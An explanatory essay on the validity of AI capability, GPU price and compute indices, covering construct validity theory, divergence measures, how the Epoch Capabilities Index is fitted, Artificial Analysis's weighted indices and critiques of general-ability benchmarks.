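# Whether compute and AI capability indices measure what they claim to measure

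## What an index is and how one is tested

An index is a single number, computed by fixed rules from many observations, that stands for a quantity nobody observes directly. For the consumer price index, for example, statisticians collect thousands of shop prices and publish one figure for how far prices have risen. AI indices are meant to measure how capable models are, the price of renting time on the chips that run them, or how much computing power exists or goes into a model. Forecasters, exchanges and governments now rely on these indices, often with little discussion of whether they measure what their publishers claim.

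### Three kinds of index

Capability scales start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares it to an IQ test because it is meant to measure a general capability that helps with many tasks, rather than skill at a particular one. Forecasters use the ECI to judge the pace of progress, as in *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic keeps an in-house version built mostly on private benchmarks, according to a third party's page titled *Epoch AI*. Anthropic and Google both cite a rival scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November 2026 with 65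 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Price indices are meant to give the going rate for GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computation. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. The data firm Silicon Data publishes daily figures for on-demand rental, and in May CME Group (2026), which runs the world's largest derivatives exchanges, announced that it would build futures on them for traders, banks, AI developers and cloud providers. A futures contract lets a buyer lock in a price for a later month, and these would pay out in cash according to the index. In August CME set a launch date of October 5 for two contracts, one on Nvidia's H100 chip and one on the newer B200. The US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), then opened a consultation, and CME did not get approval in time,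 as Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. By October 29 the CFTC had more than 100 responses and the exchanges were still preparing to launch, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*.

Counts of computing power seem the simplest of these indices, since chips are physical objects. The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, but chips differ in speed, so adding them up requires a conversion rule. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes one such rule, the Standardized Compute Unit, which equals one H100 running 16-bit arithmetic for one hour and uses preset coefficients for other chips. Researchers use compute counts to describe the growth of the field, and commentators use them to discuss export controls. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in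 large language model evaluations*, plots Epoch AI's data and finds that the computation behind language models has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017, compared with tenfold every five years before that. *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an issue of the policy newsletter Transformer, puts the American advantage over China at roughly ten times the compute and translates that into a lead of about seven months in model capability.

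### Index, reference and target quantity

Suppose a cook distrusts a kitchen thermometer and checks it against a second one in the same pan of water. The first reads 82 degrees and the second reads 80. The first reading corresponds to the index, and the second to the reference, which is the series, score or outcome used to check an index. The water's temperature is the target quantity, the thing the cook wants to know. The two-degree gap between the readings is the divergence. The cook can see this gap but can learn the water's temperature only through an instrument. If both thermometers came from the same faulty batch, they could agree to within a tenth of a degree and both be wrong.

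GPU pricing offers a clear example of a reference that differs from its target. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) tests how a price benchmark behaves when quotes are missing. It sorts offers from one marketplace, Vast.ai, into at most six groups per GPU model, by machine size and by whether a data center hosts the machine. The reference for each model and day is the plain median across the groups, provided that at least three of them have a valid quote. It is based on 9,928 quotes covering five GPU models over 381 days. An analyst can therefore calculate exactly how far a benchmark is from that median, but neither the median nor any source the study cites gives the price of offers that nobody recorded.

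The target also depends on who uses the index. A company that rents GPUs in one region on a yearly contract cares about that rent, and Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* points out that a futures hedge can fail if the index does not track the capacity a customer uses. The target is even harder to define for capability scales. Kearns observes that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics. They have little interest in the score on any given mathematics benchmark, which is a means of estimating that ability.

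The reference does not automatically deserve more trust than the index. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) illustrates this with the history of the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, and they took the mercury thermometer seriously because its readings roughly agreed with what they felt. But observers also agreed with one another on the readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists eventually worked out a theory of why mercury expands. By then, disagreement with touch was no longer a reason to reject a thermometer. Similarly, the Binet intelligence scale first won acceptance because it matched schoolteachers' opinions of their pupils, but psychologists later came to trust the test over the teachers.

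### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. The standard account of it, classical test theory, treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true score, so the variance of observed scores is the sum of true-score variance and error variance. Reliability is the true-score share of that total, Var(θ) / Var(φ). If scores across a set of models have a variance of 100 and error accounts for 10 of it, the reliability is 0.9.

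Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that nearly all AI evaluations adopt this model without mentioning it, simply by averaging right and wrong answers, and that it suits AI systems badly. A language model's answers shift in systematic ways with the wording of a question, the settings that control how the model picks its words, and the surrounding prompt. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for each:

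φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here i is the question, xᵢ its wording, h the settings and c the context. A benchmark typically contains one wording of each question. If an evaluator runs it fifty times under the same conditions, the random error εᵢ averages out, but the effect of the wording, s(xᵢ), stays the same in every run. The result is highly reliable but may still not measure what it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an extreme case from a review of benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks, a score that would be about the same on every run.

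Those tasks lack construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept its makers claim it captures. The term comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what publishers should investigate before releasing a psychological test. Cronbach and Meehl, both members, set out the reasoning in 1955. The committee recognized four kinds of validity. Two of them, predictive and concurrent validity, rest on correlating a test with an outside "criterion", which is a reference in the sense used above. The criterion comes later than the test for predictive validity and at about the same time for concurrent validity. Content validity rests on how the tester chose the items. The committee added construct validity for cases where neither a criterion nor a body of items fully defines the quality being tested.

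Cronbach and Meehl give an example of such an argument. A test correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. As a statement about sweating, that needs no further defense. But to say that the test measures proneness to anxiety is an interpretation, and others are possible, such as that it measures academic ambition. The test also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (.45) and with an established anxiety scale (.68), as a theory of anxiety would predict. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which counts against ambition. The whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations, supports the anxiety interpretation.

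They also insisted that validity is a matter of degree, and that the useful task is to put bounds on it. For example, a proposed test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge, might correlate at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 16% (.40²) of the creativity test's reliable variance would then have nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlated at .60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, a tentative lower bound on the creative share would be 36% (.60²). The creative share would then lie between 36% and 84%. That range is wide, but it is far more informative to a user of the test than simply calling the test "valid".

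Content validity is evidence that the items in a test fairly sample the whole domain they stand for. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities named in the European Union's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the Act, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up, 31.2% concerned reliability of performance, and none concerned evading human oversight or self-replication. An index built from those questions could measure the first two subjects very well, but it would lack content validity as a measure of everything on the Act's list.

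Predictive validity is evidence that a measure predicts an outcome that was not used to build it. The content of the test hardly matters for this purpose. Cronbach and Meehl note that an employer has no interest in whether an applicant can arrange blocks, but a score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. For an AI benchmark, the natural outcome to predict is how well a system performs in practical use.

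The remaining two terms come from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). Convergent validity is evidence that measures of the same concept agree. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different concepts agree less than measures of the same concept do. Campbell and Fiske saw reliability and validity as two regions of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between attempts to measure a trait by the most similar methods available, and validity is agreement between attempts that use the most different methods. Using different methods matters because every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and two tests can agree because they share a method.

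Their remedy was to measure several traits, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one table. In their invented example, trait A under method 1 has a reliability of .89. It correlates at .57 with trait A under method 2, at .51 with trait B under method 1, and at .22 with trait B under method 2. The correlation for the same trait under different methods is higher than the one for different traits under the same method, as it should be, but only by .06. The drop from .51 to .22 roughly shows how much agreement the shared method creates on its own.

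Real tables turned out worse. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, peer ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The peer ratings mostly captured something about being rated by classmates. Campbell and Fiske's classic case of failed discrimination is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Its subtests correlated with one another (.23 to .31) no better than with subtests of general mental alertness.

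Later theorists stopped treating content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity as separate properties of a test and began treating them as kinds of evidence for a single judgment about a particular use. Shepard (2016) traces the change to reforms that began in the 1970s. It led to the definition that the main American professional bodies for testing now share, in which validity is the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. An index of GPU rents, for example, might work well for following the market from month to month but badly for deciding what one firm owes another. The choice among the measures of divergence below also depends on the use.

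### Measures of divergence

Let Iₜ be the value of the index and Rₜ the value of the reference at time t, for n points in time. (For a capability index, t can run over models instead, though changes then need some order, such as release date.) The mean difference is the average gap with its sign kept:

Mean difference = (1/n) Σ (Iₜ − Rₜ)

It shows whether the index runs high or low overall, and errors in opposite directions cancel: an index that is ten cents too high one day and ten cents too low the next has a mean difference of zero. Mean absolute error drops the signs, so that nothing cancels, and root mean squared error squares the gaps before averaging, which gives large misses extra weight:

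Mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |Iₜ − Rₜ|

Root mean squared error = √[(1/n) Σ (Iₜ − Rₜ)²]

The correlation of levels ignores the size of the gap and looks at whether the two series are above and below their own averages, Ī and R̄, at the same times. It runs from −1 to 1:

r = Σ (Iₜ − Ī)(Rₜ − R̄) / √[Σ (Iₜ − Ī)² × Σ (Rₜ − R̄)²]

For the correlation of changes, one applies the same formula to the steps from each point to the next, Iₜ − Iₜ₋₁ and Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁, in place of the values themselves. Rank correlation, in the version due to the psychologist Charles Spearman, keeps only the order. With dₜ as the difference between a point's rank in the index and its rank in the reference, and no ties:

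ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dₜ² / [n(n² − 1)]

The first three measures need an index and a reference in the same unit. Prices in dollars per hour have such a unit, but Epoch AI calls the ECI's scale arbitrary and fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Choosing 13 and 15 instead would have changed every gap between the ECI and another scale without changing any correlation. Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark, which can be compared with actual scores in percentage points.

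An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A reference gives the rental price of a GPU on five days, and an index is exactly 20% too high each day.

| Day | Reference (dollars per GPU-hour) | Index (dollars per GPU-hour) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 2.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2.80 | 3.36 | 0.56 |

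The five gaps add up to 2.50 dollars, so the mean difference is 0.50 dollars. All of them are positive, so the mean absolute error is also 0.50. The squared gaps add up to 1.2772, so their mean is 0.2554. The root mean squared error is the square root of that mean, about 0.505. It is slightly more than 0.50 because the gaps differ in size.

For the correlation of levels, the numerator and denominator are both 0.816, so the correlation is exactly 1. The reference changes by +0.50, −0.30, +0.80 and −0.20, and the index by +0.60, −0.36, +0.96 and −0.24. Each change in the index is 1.2 times the matching change in the reference, so the correlation of changes is also 1. Both series rank the days in the same order, so every dₜ is zero and the rank correlation is 1.

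Some statistics combine the two concerns. Caban recommends a form of the intraclass correlation for continuous scores from two fixed raters when the scores should match in absolute value as well as ranking. This statistic falls when one series sits above the other, and it is about 0.61 on these five days.

A firm whose bill depends on the index needs the mean difference, which shows that it will overpay by 50 cents an hour. Someone who follows the index to learn whether rents rose or fell since yesterday needs the correlation of changes, and someone who wants to know which day was cheapest needs only the ranks.

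## The view that agreement between benchmarks shows a capability index works

People who build capability scales defend them mainly by pointing to agreement between benchmarks. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when one tests mathematics and another programming. The builders infer that benchmarks share a large common component, which a statistical model can extract as a single number. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is an argument from convergent validity. The builders also want such a number because individual benchmarks quickly stop being useful for comparing models.

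### Benchmark saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. To find out how common this is, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 widely used text benchmarks. For each one they took the five best scores on a leaderboard and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance could produce. If s₁ and s₅ are those two scores and n is the number of questions, their saturation index S is:

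SE = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n]

S = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅)/SE]²)

S is close to 1 when the differences between the top five models' scores are within the noise, and close to 0 when the scores are clearly different. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%. SE is then about 4 percentage points, the gap is half of that, and S is 0.78. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of 0.7 or higher high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. The share of benchmarks with high saturation was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping test questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

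The count of 29 depends on an unusual formula for SE. Ordinary sampling theory divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by the square root of n so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. Dividing by n lowers SE in the example to 0.4 points and S to practically zero, so the same scores would count as unsaturated. When they recalculated with n, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The order therefore depends much less on the choice of formula than the claim that about half of benchmarks are saturated. They also found that larger tests saturate less, but the formula partly guarantees this because a larger n shrinks SE.

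A saturated benchmark can no longer track progress, even if saturation means that models have mastered the task. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark can compare only models that score in the middle of its range, and models now pass through the middle quickly. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's first GPT model and the much better GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the later models o1 and o3 would both score nearly perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A test designer could spread the questions over a wider range of difficulty, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that this leaves few questions at each level and makes the results noisier.

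The usual response is to write a harder benchmark. That separates the new models again, but nobody can compare their scores with those of older models that took only the old benchmark. Stitching makes the comparison possible if some models have taken both. Their results show how much harder the new benchmark is, so an analyst can put both benchmarks on one scale.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

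Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, set out the method behind the ECI. Google DeepMind paid for the research, though Epoch AI owns and runs the index itself. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly the score climbs around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better, but over a shorter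 range.

The curve comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test difficulty and test-taker ability together. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. They normally apply it to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues use each AI model's average score on a whole benchmark, because question-level results are often unavailable. They acknowledge that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would double its weight, even though the underlying answers had not changed.

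The 2025 paper covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or 6,802 possible scores, but Ho and colleagues had only 1,324. They fitted the curve to those and left the other four-fifths blank. They also dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI now requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end is weak evidence of capability.

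Leaving missing scores blank is safe only if whether a score is missing is unrelated to how well the model would have done. Developers can violate this condition by publishing good results and withholding bad ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could bias the index. To limit the problem, it runs some benchmarks itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

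Estimating a benchmark's difficulty requires knowing how capable the models are, and vice versa, so the method estimates both together. The version in the 2025 paper finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between actual and expected scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. For the current index, Epoch AI instead uses Bayesian statistics, starting with a wide range of possible values for each quantity and using the scores to narrow it to a probability distribution. The same calculation also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Neither version uses release dates, training compute or developer names. This matters to the builders' case because a steady rise in capability over time then comes from the scores rather than from an assumption about progress.

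The scores alone do not fix the scale. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores as they were, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65 at its high-effort setting. For the public index, Epoch AI first fits the model on a raw scale and then stretches and shifts the results so that two models land on fixed values:

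ECI_m = 130 + 20 × (C_m − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Here C_Sonnet is the raw capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI treats the resulting scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but this assumption is open to objection.

### A worked example

The scores below come from Epoch AI's published data. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition exam for strong high-school students.

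| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | no score | 87% |

To keep the arithmetic short, let both slopes be 1 and let GSM8K have a difficulty of 0. Turning the logistic formula around gives the distance between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty from the score p:

C − D = ln[p / (1 − p)]

GPT-4o mini's 91% on GSM8K gives it a capability of ln(0.91/0.09) = 2.31. Its 7% on the competition paper gives ln(0.07/0.93) = −2.59, so the competition paper's difficulty is 2.31 + 2.59 = 4.90. GPT-5's 87% on the same paper gives ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90, so its capability is 4.90 + 1.90 = 6.80. The formula then predicts that GPT-5 should score 99.9% on GSM8K, the score missing from the table.

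The method can also compare models that have no benchmark in common. In the same data, Meta's Llama 2-70B has a GSM8K score of 70% and no score on the competition paper. Its capability is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, which is 5.95 units below GPT-5's. The two models can be compared because GPT-4o mini has scores on both tests.

The comparison depends on which model is used as the bridge between the two tests. The original GPT-4 also took both and scored 92% and 1%. With GPT-4 as the only bridge, the difficulty of the competition paper rises from 4.90 to 7.04, and the gap between Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 grows from 5.95 to 8.09. Nearly all of the change comes from using a score of 1% on the competition paper instead of 7%. Near the bottom of the curve, those six percentage points amount to 2.0 units of capability, while a drop from 50% to 44% amounts to only 0.24. The true slopes are also not both 1,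 and a handful of scores is too few to estimate them. The full index handles both problems by using many bridges and requiring scores in the middle of the range.

### Uncertainty and current scores

Epoch AI publishes a 90% credible interval (the 5th to the 95th percentile of the estimated distribution) for every model except the two anchors, whose scores are fixed by definition. Each interval describes a model's position relative to the anchors and tends to be wider for models further from them. In Epoch AI's table of scores, GPT-5.1 is close to an anchor at 149.6, with an interval from 148.6 to 150.8. LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, is at 96.0, with an interval from 85.6 to 103.4.

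The highest ECI score so far is 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Epoch Brief of November 11. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on November 17, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. The leading models of the summer were well below this:

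| Model | Release (2026) | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For models without this ability, the rate was 6 points a year. The score rose about 11.5 points in the five months between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, roughly twice the rate of 14 points a year.

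Small differences in scores deserve less confidence. The top-scoring model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Some of the margins were tiny. OpenAI's o3-pro passed o3 by less than half a point, but o3-pro's interval is more than five points wide. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index with new data. Llama 2-70B scored 116.8 in one published version and 113.6 in the source for the table above, so comparisons between models should use scores from a single version.

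### The checks that the builders offer

The index's builders take correlations between benchmarks as support for a single scale. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks (15 according to its description of the analysis) rank the models they share, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This suggests that a mathematics benchmark is almost as informative about how models rank at coding as another coding benchmark is.

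Epoch AI itself gives two reasons for caution about the exact values. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common, and with five models, swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation from 1 to 0.9. The correlations also depend on the range of models covered. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures "time horizons", or how long a person would need for the tasks a model can complete. Its results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. The 0.73 therefore partly reflects newer models being better at nearly everything.

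The ECI agrees even more closely with its component benchmarks, with a median of 0.90 and a range of 0.46 to 0.96. This is weak evidence because, as Epoch AI points out, each of those benchmarks helps determine the ECI.

Ho and colleagues also checked how well the formula reproduces the scores, using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. It averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. There were exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse on GeoBench, which tests identifying places from images. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) describes a similar pattern, which bears on whether one factor is enough to explain the scores.

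A formula with many adjustable numbers can fit data more easily, and this one has 253 for 1,324 scores. Ho and colleagues therefore ran a tenfold cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the formula to nine-tenths of the scores and predicting the rest. R² was 0.86, with a mean squared error of 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical miss of about ten percentage points. A simpler curve, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, did just as well. The cross-validation is the most direct support for stitching, since the method is supposed to fill in missing scores. It is still a fairly easy test, because other scores from the same AI model stay in the data, and anyone who knew only a model's release date could probably guess some of its scores.

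Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. They used about 60% of METR's models to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested it on the other 40%, where R² was 0.85. When they repeated this with each of the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data, the median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, where a high value is more likely to arise by chance. The combined scale thus matched results from outside the index better than a typical benchmark did, as one would expect if stitching benchmarks together averages out the quirks of single tests. But both capability and time horizons rise over time, which alone would produce some of the match.

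The choice of benchmarks seems to have only a modest effect on the overall trend. In the full data, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted the index 100 times. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Removing benchmarks at random does not reveal the effect of a bias in the whole collection, which Ho and colleagues think probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

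### Indices with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, builds its indices differently. Its staff decide which tests to include and how much each one counts, and the index is a weighted average:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k

The weights w add up to 1, and s₁ to s_k are the model's scores on the k components. Artificial Analysis publishes indices for particular professions, along with their weights, which it bases on how often each kind of task comes up in that work. AutomationBench-AA, which tests whether a model can carry out workflows across business software, counts for 35% of the strategy and operations index and 5% of the legal index. A ten-point improvement on that test therefore adds 3.5 points to the first index and 0.5 points to the second.

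This approach lets a law firm read the weights and decide whether they resemble its own work. The company behind the index also runs every component test itself, so it doesn't need to estimate missing scores. The ECI's weights instead follow from the fitted slopes and difficulties, and a user cannot easily see how much a given benchmark contributed to a model's score. No one sets these weights directly, but Epoch AI's judgment still affects them through its choice of benchmarks.

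The weakness of a weighted average shows when the tests change. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by Turkey's national broadcaster, follows the company's best-known product, the Intelligence Index, through three versions in about a week:

| Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

In version 4.2 the company removed GPQA Diamond, a saturated science test, and added new evaluations. When it added two more tests in version 4.3, a five-point lead between two models became a tie, and both scores fell by at least eight points. The company also raised the share of private tests from 20% in version 4.1 to 45% in version 4.3, to make memorized answers less useful. These changes may all have been improvements, but scores from different versions don't form a continuous series. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65 in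 November and Fable 5.1's score of 66 under version 4.1.1 therefore don't show that the newer model is worse. The ECI, by contrast, can keep a saturated benchmark in its data, where it still helps to place older models and has little effect on new ones.

With either method, scores still depend on how a model is run during the test. In late November, Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index only at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, it tied with its rivals at 62, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

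### Anthropic's in-house version

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models, have included its in-house ECI since Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. One day after releasing that card, Anthropic (2026) revised the wording to distinguish its "internal fork of ECI" from the public leaderboard. It later called the fork AECI, and the July card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on the AECI capability trajectory.

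According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of third-party notes on the Mythos Preview card, the in-house version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but few have scores on both the public and the private benchmarks, so the in-house values are not directly comparable with public ones. As with the bridge in the worked example, this small overlap provides little evidence of the relative difficulty of the two sets. The different mix of benchmarks can also change how far apart two models appear. A public 160 and an in-house 160 may therefore represent different levels of capability.

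Outsiders have little chance to check Anthropic's internal ECI. For *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with Epoch AI and METR had to read the values off a chart because Anthropic had not published them as numbers.

Anthropic uses its index mainly to look for changes in the pace of progress. It fits two straight lines to capability over time and compares their slopes. For Mythos Preview, the second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on where the analyst placed the break, according to the same notes. Anthropic attributed the steeper slope to advances by human researchers rather than to AI speeding up its own development. Ho and colleagues had tried a similar procedure on simulated data. It usually detected a real doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration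 in 38% of simulations that contained none. That rate may not apply to Anthropic's data, which nobody outside the company can examine.

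## The view that agreement leaves open what is measured

Critics of capability indices mostly accept that benchmark scores rise and fall together, but they object that this agreement does not show what the tests have in common. The tests could all measure a general ability, or they could share a flaw, such as reliance on the same style of question. Telling the two apart requires a definition of the ability that does not depend on the scores, and the critics find that benchmark makers often fail to give one.

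### Benchmarks for "general" ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks of general ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum is supposed to hold everything in the world, and it has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argue that a benchmark likewise cannot cover "general" vision or language understanding, because every dataset is finite and reflects the people who made it.

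One of their two cases is GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Its makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and screened them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. The resulting set does not cover the full range of skills that understanding a language requires, and it has nothing on how context changes meaning. Microsoft nevertheless called a 2021 result on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI". The other case is ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

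Raji and colleagues also repeat the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's point that an average of accuracy scores from different tasks is hard to interpret. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom needs 99% or more, so a five-point gain means something different on each task. This objection applies to weighted averages like those of Artificial Analysis. The ECI adjusts for how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates models, but neither adjustment reflects how useful a gain is.

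They think adding more tasks would not help, just as adding rooms would not complete the museum. They recommend using benchmarks for narrow, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as analyzing a system's errors or removing parts of it to see what each contributes.

The argument works well against the claim that a benchmark covers everything, but it is weaker against the claim that results on a sample of tasks are evidence about other tasks, which is all an index builder needs. If models rank in much the same order on tasks outside GLUE, the haphazard choice of GLUE's tasks matters less. But this agreement is informative only if the new tasks differ enough from GLUE's.

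### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark makers justify their tests. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

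One expert per paper answered a fixed set of questions about the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. A second person sorted the answers into categories, and the first checked the sorting. The main results were:

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
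| Compared results with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the 78.2% of papers that gave a definition, 47.8% dealt with a contested concept, such as harmlessness, that has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of all the papers (0.782 × 0.522) therefore gave a definition that most people in the field would accept. The 16.0% matters because small leads are often noise. On a test with 200 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so a two-point lead over another model is weak evidence that the leading model is better.

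The review also found that many benchmarks share methods. Exact matching, which marks an answer right only if it is identical to the stored one, was at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of benchmarks. Multiple-choice questions appeared in 40.0%, and 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. Campbell and Fiske's warning about shared methods applies here, because a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark may rank models alike partly because both penalize a model that gets the answer format wrong. Shared methods could explain some of the agreement that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories, though the review does not show how much.

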